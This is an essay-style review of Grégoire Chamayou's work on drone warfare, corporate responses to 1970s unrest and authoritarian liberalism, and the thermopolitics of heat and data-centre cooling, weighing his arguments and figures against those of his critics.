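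Chamayou rejects the official argument that drones are better at distinguishing militants from civilians because they are precise. He compares it to claiming that a sharp guillotine is better at telling the guilty from the innocent. On 17 March 2011 an American strike hit a gathering at Datta Khel in Pakistan because the men's behaviour fitted that of al-Qaeda militants. They were holding a jirga, a traditional assembly, to settle a local dispute, and between 19 and 30 civilians are thought to have died. In Afghanistan the previous September, analysts following telephone data mistook Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning in an election, for a Taliban leader, and the strike killed him and nine others. A more accurate missile would have made no difference in either case.

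Jeangène Vilmer calls the criticism of signature strikes excellent, but thinks it condemns a policy rather than the aircraft. He also rejects the guillotine comparison, because a drone carries cameras as well as missiles. A crew who see a man burying a bomb in a road can stop him before it kills anyone. This reply is good but limited, because the crew in Uruzgan watched for hours and became more confident in a false conclusion.

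Chamayou also argues that the drone, which is supposed to be good at distinguishing fighters from civilians, removes the combat that made the distinction visible. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers on the ground can see who is shooting at them. If there are no soldiers there, nobody is shooting, and the drone's crew have to guess from behaviour who would fight if he could. Gregory finds this argument powerful for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, but not for Afghanistan, where drones often supported troops under fire. It fits the attack on the convoy in Uruzgan less well, because American troops were nearby.

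The best evidence on precision favours Chamayou. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Gregory cites Larry Lewis's 2013 study of military records from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. Lewis found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. Commanders may have given drones different missions, so the figure doesn't prove that the drones themselves were to blame. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better cameras alone protect civilians.

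### Necro-ethics

Chamayou told an interviewer that he wrote the book because philosophers in the United States and Israel were helping armies justify targeted assassination. He calls their work "necro-ethics". He accuses these philosophers of teaching how to kill well, whereas ethics has traditionally been about how to live and die well.

One target is a 2005 article by Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin of the Israeli army's National Defense College. They ranked the people whom a state fighting terrorism should protect from harm, as Gregory sets out:

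| Priority | Whom the state should protect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its own citizens who are not fighting |
| 2 | Foreigners uninvolved in terror, in territory it effectively controls |
| 3 | Its own soldiers in combat |
| 4 | Foreigners uninvolved in terror, outside its effective control |
| 5 | Foreigners indirectly involved in terror |
| 6 | Foreigners directly involved in terror, whom it may harm as required |

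Their main premise is that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, whose life is worth as much as anyone's. The state therefore needs a compelling reason to risk it, and they don't think the safety of terrorists' neighbours is always such a reason. Chamayou objects that they have replaced the line between soldiers and civilians with one between citizens and foreigners. This is nearly right, but nationality isn't their only criterion. They rank foreign bystanders above the state's soldiers in territory the state controls, and below them elsewhere.

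Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit attacked the ranking in 2009. They argued that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians because this is the one moral line all sides in a war can accept. In their view, an army should take as much care around enemy civilians as around its own. Their reply is stronger than Chamayou's because it explains what everyone would lose if the ranking became normal.

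Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, defends a more modest claim in "Moral Predators" (2010). He starts from the principle that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks, even for a good cause. Because a drone spares its pilot such risks, he argues, commanders have a duty to use it if the mission is just and the drone does the job as well as a manned aircraft. He adds that they must not protect the pilot by putting civilians in greater danger. If a drone makes it any harder to distinguish civilians from fighters or to keep the harm proportionate, they should not use it.

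Chamayou argues that Strawser escapes a moral conflict by trusting in a machine. An army usually has to choose between protecting its own people and protecting bystanders, and Strawser thinks the drone can do both. His evidence included an Israeli operator's praise for a missile's camera, which Chamayou traced to an arms maker's publicity, and a study of strikes in Pakistan whose data ended in 2007, before the campaign's peak. Chamayou also argues that the danger from which the drone saves people is the army's own power to kill.

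Jeangène Vilmer thinks that last argument is too broad. The laws of war ban some weapons because they are crueller than others, so one way of killing can be more humane than another. He also says Chamayou plays on the two meanings of the French word *humain*, "human" and "humane", and remarks that a Métro train is no less humane for being driverless.

The duty Strawser proposes is hard to reject if one grants his conditions. It is not a defence of the CIA's campaign, and he acknowledges that people misuse drones. Chamayou is more convincing when he questions whether the conditions hold. On that question, Lewis's figures matter more than the arms maker's brochure, because by Strawser's own rule commanders would have a duty not to use a drone that endangered more civilians.

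### A state that can do without soldiers

In the last part of the book, Chamayou turns from the people targeted by drones to the citizens of the country that uses them. Kant had hoped that citizens would hesitate to approve wars they had to fight in. Chamayou argues that drones weaken this restraint, and he calls the result "democratic militarism". In his chapter on the drone's weaknesses, he adds that enemies who can't reach the soldiers may attack civilians at home instead.

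This leads him to question a common defence of drones, that other weapons would have killed more bystanders. The comparison assumes that the government would have used those weapons. Perhaps, he says, so many people would have died that the government would have done nothing. Jeangène Vilmer finds this naive. He argues that without American drones, Pakistan's own forces would have done more of the fighting, and he notes that their air force dropped 10,600 bombs on the border region between late 2008 and late 2010. But the drone campaign grew to its peak of 122 strikes in a year during the same period. The strikes didn't keep Pakistan from bombing, so he can't conclude from these figures that ending the strikes would have led to more bombing.

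When the book came out, armies had no working robots that chose their own human targets, though Chamayou noted advanced projects to build them. He feared that such weapons would leave nobody accountable for a wrongful death. In the Uruzgan strike, a pilot, a camera operator, video analysts and a ground commander already shared the decision to attack. If a machine picks the target, the commander can blame the programmers, and they can blame the commander or the machine.

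He also saw a political danger, because rulers have always depended on people willing to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. Near the end of the transcript, once women and children are visible, the camera operator says he wouldn't be comfortable firing on them. A robot would feel no such discomfort, though supporters of autonomous weapons reply that it would feel no fear or desire for revenge either. Jeangène Vilmer's reminder of Haditha, the Iraqi town where US Marines killed civilians after a roadside bomb in 2005, supports them on that point. But it doesn't answer Chamayou's worry about governments, since soldiers' ability to refuse matters even if many never use it.

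### Translation and reception

Janet Lloyd's English translation appeared as *A Theory of the Drone* in the United States and as *Drone Theory* in Britain. English PEN, the writers' association, described the book as "a rigorous polemic".

Academic readers have mostly taken the book seriously, even where they disagree with it. Gregory wrote at least twelve posts on the French edition before it was translated. He often finds the argument overstated, but in *Ideology of the drone* he defends Chamayou as subtler than Jeangène Vilmer allows, and more alert to the fear of people who live under drones. David Wills of Brown University, in *The Drone Penal Colony* (2018), calls the book "provocative and insightful". The Royal Air Force's journal was still reviewing it in 2023. In that review, *Book Review* (2023), Harry Brierley discusses the book in the context of what he sees as a frustrating gap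 between popular writing on drones, which often lacks depth, and scholarship that few people outside universities read.

Chamayou also worked with the artist Julien Prévieux and the Paris Opera to turn his ideas about pattern-of-life analysis into a short film, *Patterns of Life*.

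## What has he written about since the drone book?

At the end of *Théorie du drone*, Chamayou worried about rulers who no longer need soldiers willing to obey them. His next book, *La Société ingouvernable* (2018), is about people who refused to obey, mostly in the United States around 1970, and how business leaders responded. Since then he has studied who has to work in the heat, who gets cooled and who decides.

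Andrew Brown translated the 2018 book into English as *The Ungovernable Society* (2021), Michael Halfbrodt into German as *Die unregierbare Gesellschaft*, Letícia Mei into Brazilian Portuguese as *A sociedade ingovernável*, and Alcira Bixio into Spanish as *La sociedad ingobernable*.

### The company as a private government

In the early 1970s American workers were striking, activists were attacking corporations, and officials were writing new social and environmental rules. Conservative intellectuals called this a crisis of "governability". Chamayou asks how the defenders of business understood the crisis and how they proposed to respond. He treats the large company as a "private government" and complains that philosophers have had theories of state power since the seventeenth century but have almost nothing comparable on the corporation.

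The economic historian Karl Polanyi described how societies protect themselves when markets expand. Chamayou thinks business leaders began a counter-movement against that protection in the 1970s, and that it continues today. It is often called neoliberalism, but he doesn't think its leaders followed one doctrine. Many of their techniques had no basis in the writings of neoliberalism's founders, and some contradicted them.

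He calls the book a "history from above". He builds much of it out of quotations, sometimes placing a Nobel laureate in economics next to a specialist in breaking unions. It is lively, but the reader learns more about what consultants and columnists recommended than about what companies did. Chamayou accepts this limitation and says he is writing a genealogy of concepts, not an economic or political history.

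### Revolt on the assembly line

Around 1970, 5 per cent of General Motors' workers were absent without a good reason on an average day. The figure doubled on Mondays and Fridays, and in some plants it reached 20 per cent in summer. One car worker, when asked, said he didn't know what a summer Monday in the factory was like because he had never been there on one.

The company responded with harder discipline. At Lordstown, Ohio, a new management team took over in 1971, cut jobs and raised the speed of the line from 60 cars an hour to nearly twice that. A worker had 36 seconds to carry out eight operations. Managers dismissed one man for arriving a minute late and suspended another for yodelling. One car reached the end of the line with all its unfitted parts laid out neatly inside the body. In March 1972 the workers, whose average age was 28, went on strike, and after about a month the company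 went back to the old speed. (Chamayou calls this a wildcat strike, but the workers had voted for it through their union.)

Chamayou is most interested in the managers' dilemma. Managers knew that harsher discipline was making things worse. Reformers recommended letting workers take part in decisions, and pointed to a dog-food factory in Topeka, Kansas, where teams ran much of the production themselves. But many managers feared workers who could do without them. Bill Watson, who worked in a Detroit car plant, described how about fifty workers devised a faster way to do a six-week inventory. Management stopped them for bypassing the proper channels of authority, although their method would have saved the company wages.

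In Chamayou's account, the solution to the dilemma lay outside the factory. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who visited an assembly line in 1970 remarked that the young workers didn't seem to be afraid. Jobs were plentiful, unions were strong, and the unemployed could claim benefits. Gilbert Burck complained in *Fortune* the next year that such "shock absorbers" let strikers wait in comfort for the employer to give in. Chamayou concludes that a company, unlike a prison that keeps order by stopping people from leaving, does so by threatening to throw them out. The threat works only if life outside is hard, so how much discipline workers will accept depends on how insecure life is outside the factory.

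This explains well why managers lost interest in participation once unemployment returned, but it is weaker evidence of a plan. Chamayou repeats the claim that the Nixon administration brought on the recession of 1969–70 to put workers in their place. But inflation was close to 6 per cent, which was reason enough to slow the economy.

### How to talk to a boycott

Companies also faced opponents they couldn't dismiss. In 1974 British activists published *The Baby Killer*, a booklet about Nestlé's marketing of powdered baby milk in poor countries, where many mothers had no clean water to mix it with and couldn't read the instructions. Nestlé sued a Swiss group that had translated the booklet, which made the booklet famous. American activists called a boycott in July 1977, and more than 700 organisations had joined within four years. Nestlé approached a psychoanalyst about its staff's low morale,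 as Chamayou recounts in *The Production of the Dominant Dialogy*, an excerpt from the English edition.

In January 1981 Nestlé hired Rafael Pagan, a former military intelligence officer. His colleague Jack Mongoven started by writing on the wall the principles of Clausewitz, whom Chamayou had translated. Mongoven described the campaign in 1985 to one of the boycott's organisers, Douglas Johnson, over dinner in São Paulo, and Chamayou quotes Johnson's record of the conversation. The activists had little money, but they had the support of churches, teachers and scientists. Pagan's team set out to take that support away. Another member, Ronald Duchin, later explained their method to a meeting of cattle farmers:

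| Type of activist | What they want, according to Duchin | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals | To change the whole system | Isolate them |
| Opportunists | Visibility, power, perhaps a job | Let them think they have won something |
| Idealists | To do what is right | Persuade them that their campaign harms others |
| Realists | A workable compromise | Negotiate with them |

Talking to critics was therefore a way of fighting them, and Chamayou lists what a company gains from it. The company learns its opponents' plans early, keeps the dispute out of public view and takes up their leaders' time with meetings. It can also win over the moderates, benefit from their good reputation and dismiss everyone else as incapable of dialogue. Meanwhile, management theorists were praising dialogue as the ethical way to communicate, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Chamayou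 considers the ethics and the strategy two sides of one practice, which he calls the "dominant dialogy", a pun on "dominant ideology".

Pagan and his colleagues sold this method for a living, so their account of its success should be read with some caution. The boycott ended in 1984, after Nestlé agreed to follow the World Health Organization's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. Chamayou thinks Pagan embraced the idea of a code to sabotage its content, but the activists had also been demanding a code. They revived the boycott in 1988, accusing Nestlé of breaking its promise. If the accusation was true, Chamayou's suspicion was justified, but the revival also meant that the many meetings had evidently not worn the activists out.

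### Authoritarian liberalism

The last part of Chamayou's *La société ingouvernable* (La Fabrique, 2018) is about the state. In a 1975 report for the Trilateral Commission, a private forum of politicians, business people and academics, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that democracies had worked efficiently partly because some groups stayed out of politics. Black Americans, women and others were now making demands that he feared would overload the government. In a chapter that the publisher released as an extract, Chamayou notes that some on the left saw the unrest as a refusal to be governed, while the right saw it as an endless demand for more government.

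Economists of the "public choice" school, who analysed elections as a market, argued that governments gave in because politicians win votes by promising to spend money, and their successors lose votes if they cut that spending. On this theory, opponents of the welfare state could expect to keep losing under the existing rules of democracy.

Authoritarian liberalism was a way of changing those rules. Chamayou calls a power authoritarian when it claims to be the only true author of the political will. A government moves in that direction when it weakens parliament, represses protest, or cuts back union rights and press freedom. It is liberal on the economy, where it refuses to redistribute wealth or interfere with business owners. *Predatory Capitalism* (Abdallah, 2022) quotes his shorter description, "strong with the weak and weak with the strong".

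Chamayou traces authoritarian liberalism to a speech that Carl Schmitt gave to more than 1,500 people at an employers' congress in Düsseldorf on 23 November 1932. Franz von Papen had just resigned as chancellor and Hitler was demanding the post, but Schmitt avoided that subject and talked about the state and the economy. Chamayou (2020) examines the argument closely in *1932, naissance du libéralisme autoritaire*. Schmitt thought that the German state was interfering everywhere because it was too weak to refuse favours to parties and interest groups. In Chamayou's paraphrase, employers who wanted less state would first need more of it. Schmitt wanted a state that firmly controlled the army and the mass media and would crush its enemies at home, because only a state like that could refuse the many people who would object to its withdrawing from the economy.

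Hermann Heller coined the phrase "authoritarian liberalism" to attack this programme. In *Authoritarian Liberalism?* (March 1933), he described a state that would give up social policy while tightening its control over politics and intellectual life. He also thought such a state would be weak, because no government could keep its authority for long while its economic policy hurt nine-tenths of the population. Heller died in exile in Madrid that November, aged 42, while Schmitt lived to 96 and became one of the most cited political thinkers of the century. Chamayou published the two texts together in *Du libéralisme autoritaire* so that people would read Schmitt alongside his largely forgotten opponent.

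The economist Friedrich Hayek connects the 1930s with the 1970s in Chamayou's history. Hayek wanted constitutional limits to stop elected majorities from interfering with the market, and he defended Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile. He told a Chilean newspaper in 1981 that he would rather have a liberal dictator than a democratic government without liberalism. Chamayou adapts "catallaxy", Hayek's term for the spontaneous order of the market, to coin "catallarchy", a regime in which markets control those who govern.

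Others had revived Heller's phrase before Chamayou. Renato Cristi published a book on Schmitt and authoritarian liberalism in 1998, and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck returned to the 1932 dispute in 2015. Later writers have built on Chamayou's edition. Pierre Dardot and his colleagues, for example, count Schmitt among the fathers of authoritarian liberalism, according to La Vie des idées' *Damn neo liberalism*.

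### What reviewers made of it

*Un libéralisme autoritaire est-il possible ?* (2021), a review of the edition in the journal *Critique*, rejects the concept of authoritarian liberalism. The reviewer argues that liberals of every kind have opposed the abuse of authority, and that Schmitt called himself an anti-liberal. Even his economics were not very liberal, since in the 1932 speech he wanted the state to keep some enterprises, such as the post, and cartels and chambers of commerce to run a large area between the state and the market.

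The review also faults Chamayou's handling of history. He stresses how much Schmitt had in common with the ordoliberals, German economists who wanted a strong state to enforce competition. But he doesn't mention that two of them, Alexander Rüstow and Wilhelm Röpke, went into exile in 1933, the year Schmitt joined the Nazi party. The omission is serious because the essay holds both Schmitt and the ordoliberals partly responsible for Nazism.

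The objection to the concept is less convincing. Heller meant that Schmitt's state would be liberal towards the owners of capital and authoritarian towards everybody else, not that Schmitt was a liberal in politics. The passage on cartels is a stronger objection, because a cartel is not a free market, which makes it harder to connect Schmitt to Hayek. Hayek wrote in a footnote that Schmitt had seen the weakness of an all-powerful democracy very clearly, but had taken the wrong side, morally and intellectually.

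Other readers have been more favorable. In *L'émergence d'un libéralisme disciplinaire*, Cabannes (2019) calls the 2018 book important. He also describes Chamayou as an *agrégé* in philosophy, a detail that is missing from the publishers' profiles. Abdallah, who teaches management in Montreal, raises no objections and is glad to see a philosopher critique the texts on which her discipline is based.

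In her preface to the Brazilian edition, Yasmin Afshar says Chamayou completed his philosophy studies at the ENS in Lyon. She values his observation that governments can often depoliticise a society without using force, and suggests that, in light of his concept, Emmanuel Macron and Jair Bolsonaro have more in common than one might think. That could equally count against the concept, since Bolsonaro has openly admired a military dictatorship and Macron has not.

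### Wet bulbs and weavers

Chamayou's research on heat, published from the ENS in Paris, starts with the "wet-bulb" temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in a damp cloth. Evaporation cools the bulb much as sweat cools a person, so the reading is well below the ordinary temperature in dry air and equal to it in saturated air. Climate scientists use this measure because above a certain wet-bulb temperature sweating no longer cools the body, and anyone who stays in such air for a few hours dies.

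In his 2025 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Chamayou traces the index to the physiologist J. S. Haldane, who studied hot mines at the start of the twentieth century. Haldane reported in 1905 that continuous hard work became impracticable above a wet-bulb temperature of 78°F (25.5°C). Cotton weavers in Lancashire were working in similar conditions. Their employers blew steam into the weaving sheds because damp thread breaks less often, and the weavers campaigned for years against this "steaming".

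Chamayou calls the subject "thermopolitics", by which he means both the government of temperatures and the conflict over them. He finds two conflicting standards in it, one based on the temperature at which workers become less productive and the other on what kind of air is fit for people to live in. As in *Les Corps vils*, some people bear a danger from which others benefit.

Chamayou also argues in the article that the limit of human tolerance in some recent research, usually a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, is too high judging by the old experiments. If he is right, climate change could make parts of the world unliveable sooner than those studies predict. Recent laboratory research, which he cites in his next article, also puts the limit lower. But Haldane's figure of 25.5°C was a limit for hard work, so it doesn't mean that people at rest would die at that temperature.

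### From coal mines to data centres

In a 2026 article in *Radical Philosophy*, Chamayou argues that computers have depended on air conditioning from the start. The engineers who tested the UNIVAC I in Philadelphia in 1949–50 called their building "Death Valley" and worked in shorts and undershirts. He opens the article with an incident on 27 November 2025, when the cooling failed at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, and trading in futures on oil, gold and American government debt stopped within hours.

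Chamayou takes his main idea from *The Coal Question* (1865) by the economist William Stanley Jevons. The book is famous for the "Jevons paradox", the idea that more efficient engines can increase coal use because people buy and run more of them. Chamayou finds a second paradox in it. Steam power let miners dig deeper, but deeper mines are hotter, so the men do less work and the owners pay more for ventilation. Jevons mentioned a Cornish mine with air at 110 to 120°F, where nearly naked men, doused with cold water, worked for no more than twenty minutes at a time. A mine like that becomes unprofitable long before digging becomes physically impossible.

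Chamayou generalises this into a "second Jevons paradox", in which a business expands its capacity and creates an internal problem whose cost rises until further expansion is no longer profitable. In data centres the problem is heat from the chips. A standard server rack gives off 3 to 5 kilowatts of heat. Racks for AI routinely give off 20 to 50, and some clusters exceed 100.

Fans use a lot of electricity at these levels, because the power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. If a fan uses 100 watts, doubling its speed takes about eight times as much power, or 800 watts, but moves only twice as much air. Each cubic metre of air therefore takes about four times as much electricity to move.

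The industry has hit such "thermal walls" before. In the mid-1980s large computers ran on bipolar transistors, which were fast but used a lot of power. A chart from 1986 showed a chip giving off a twentieth as much heat as the same area of the sun's surface. The makers of the Cray-2 supercomputer resorted to immersing its processor in liquid. The problem eased in the early 1990s, when manufacturers switched to CMOS, a cooler type of transistor until then used in devices such as pocket calculators.

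CMOS chips then grew hotter too. For years engineers had been able to lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so a given area of chip gave off no more heat than before. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, partly because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Patrick Gelsinger of Intel had warned of the problem in 2001, with more or less the same chart of the sun. In 2004 Intel acknowledged it had hit a thermal wall.

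### Will the wall hold?

Chamayou grants that engineers got past the earlier walls, but adds that the problem came back worse each time. He leaves open whether this wall will be different.

Chamayou's history fits his pattern less neatly than he suggests. He says that once engineers run out of ways to cool a component, they can only switch to a new type that gives off less heat. The industry did that in the 1990s, but after 2004 it kept CMOS and put several slower processors on one chip. He mentions this only in a footnote, although it was a large part of how the industry carried on.

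The comparison with mines, which he calls partial, has a flaw too. Chips produce the heat that threatens them, whereas deep rock was hot before anyone dug there. Jevons's limit was also a long way off. British mines produced nearly three times as much coal in 1913 as in 1865.

Chamayou's current rack figures come from a self-published book and his fan rule from a blog, both weak sources. The rule is standard engineering, though, and the rack figures are, if anything, low for the newest equipment, since Nvidia's GB200 racks draw about 120 kilowatts. He says the industry favours immersion cooling, which he reads as a sign that a technology is near its end. But Nvidia cools the GB200 racks by running liquid through plates attached to the chips, a method he doesn't discuss. His fan calculation shows why operators are moving away from air cooling, but not that they have run out of affordable ways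 to cool chips.

He also writes that cooling takes up to 40 per cent of data centres' power, a figure from the consultancy Deloitte. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), which he cites in the same footnote, puts the share at about 7 per cent in efficient large data centres and over 30 per cent in less efficient enterprise ones. The big AI companies mostly build efficient data centres, so 40 per cent is a poor guide to how much of their power goes to cooling.

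He cites the same report for the figure that data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, a share he expects to more than double by 2030. His projection is slightly too high. In the report, consumption more than doubles, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, but the share rises to just under 3 per cent because other electricity use also grows. The agency also warns that strained grids could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects, which supports Chamayou's suggestion that a "power wall" may be forming around the thermal one.

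He ends with *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay on the future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner projected that AI would need almost all the electricity generated in the United States soon after 2030. Chamayou thinks this should have made Aschenbrenner abandon the idea of endless expansion. Instead, Aschenbrenner proposed building gas plants quickly and complained that "well-intentioned but rigid climate commitments" stood in the way. Chamayou concludes that a blind commitment to expanding AI puts technology companies on the same side as the opponents of climate policy.

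The quotation supports him, though he leaves out Aschenbrenner's fallback, which was to loosen permit rules so that companies could build solar, battery and geothermal projects faster. The curve is also a rough estimate that the energy agency doesn't share. The agency projects that all the world's data centres will use less than a quarter as much electricity in 2030 as American power stations generate today.

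Finally, Chamayou charges that companies are cooling chips while billions of people, up to four billion by 2050 in an estimate he cites, will have no air conditioning as heat waves get worse. Most of them will lack it because they are poor, and few live near the large data centres, so shutting down the servers would not cool their homes. The conflict is much more direct where a data centre draws on scarce local water or power, as protesters in New Mexico complained in a slogan he quotes, "We can't drink data".
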